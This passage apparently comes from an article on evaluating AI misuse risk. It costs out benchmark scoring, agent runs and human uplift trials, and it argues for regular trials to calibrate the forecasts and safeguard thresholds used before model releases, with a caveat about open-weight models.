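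| Agent runs | 200 sets, each with 20 subtasks and five runs per subtask, at $1 a run | $20,000 |
| Human trials | Two trials the size of Active Site's | $3.8 million |

The first two stages together make up about 0.5 per cent of the total cost. At these prices, a developer has little reason to economise on agent runs and could afford ten times as many, or much longer ones.

The 200 sets for the agent should be the 50 with the highest cheap scores and a random 150 of the other 950, rather than the top 200, because the random sample shows what the cheap score misses. If none of those 150 sets helps the agent, we can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 2 per cent of the 950, or 19 sets, would. With a random sample of only 20, the same result would put that limit at about 130 sets.

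The developer should use the human trials to correct its forecasts as well as to measure uplift. Before each trial, it should record what the benchmark scores and agent runs predict. If people gain much more than predicted, the developer should lower the score at which a model triggers extra testing or safeguards. Each trial should include a model from the previous one, so that a change in the participants isn't mistaken for a change in the models. It should also include some weaker models. If every trial tests only the newest and strongest model, benchmark scores and people's experience with AI will rise together, and the regression can't separate their effects.

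Vaccaro and colleagues suggest keeping human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. Righetti would instead run them on a regular schedule, perhaps twice a year at first and more often later. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too short for a trial. A separate series of trials could test several models together and show whether the benchmarks that companies run before each release still measure what they seem to measure. Regular trials can also catch forecasts that are too low, which would never trigger a trial themselves.

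Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials well, rather than money. AI companies could pool their contributions, or government safety institutes could run the trials. If decision-makers ever need constant evidence, Righetti suggests a continuous trial that recruits participants as companies release new models.

The six-month schedule assumes that developers can largely reverse a release. If a trial shows that a model kept on the company's own servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can strengthen its safeguards. Righetti considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But the Active Site results appeared almost eight months after the trial began. If later trials took as long, the results for a model released just after one trial began might not be published for almost 14 months, including the six months before the next trial.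 Companies could shorten this by adding new models during a trial, as Active Site did, and by getting the results before publication.

Righetti acknowledges that the argument fails if a release can't be undone, if the danger between trials is too great, or if the trials are too far apart. Open-weight models are the clearest case of a release that can't be undone, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A human trial can inform the decision to release such a model only if it finishes before the release.
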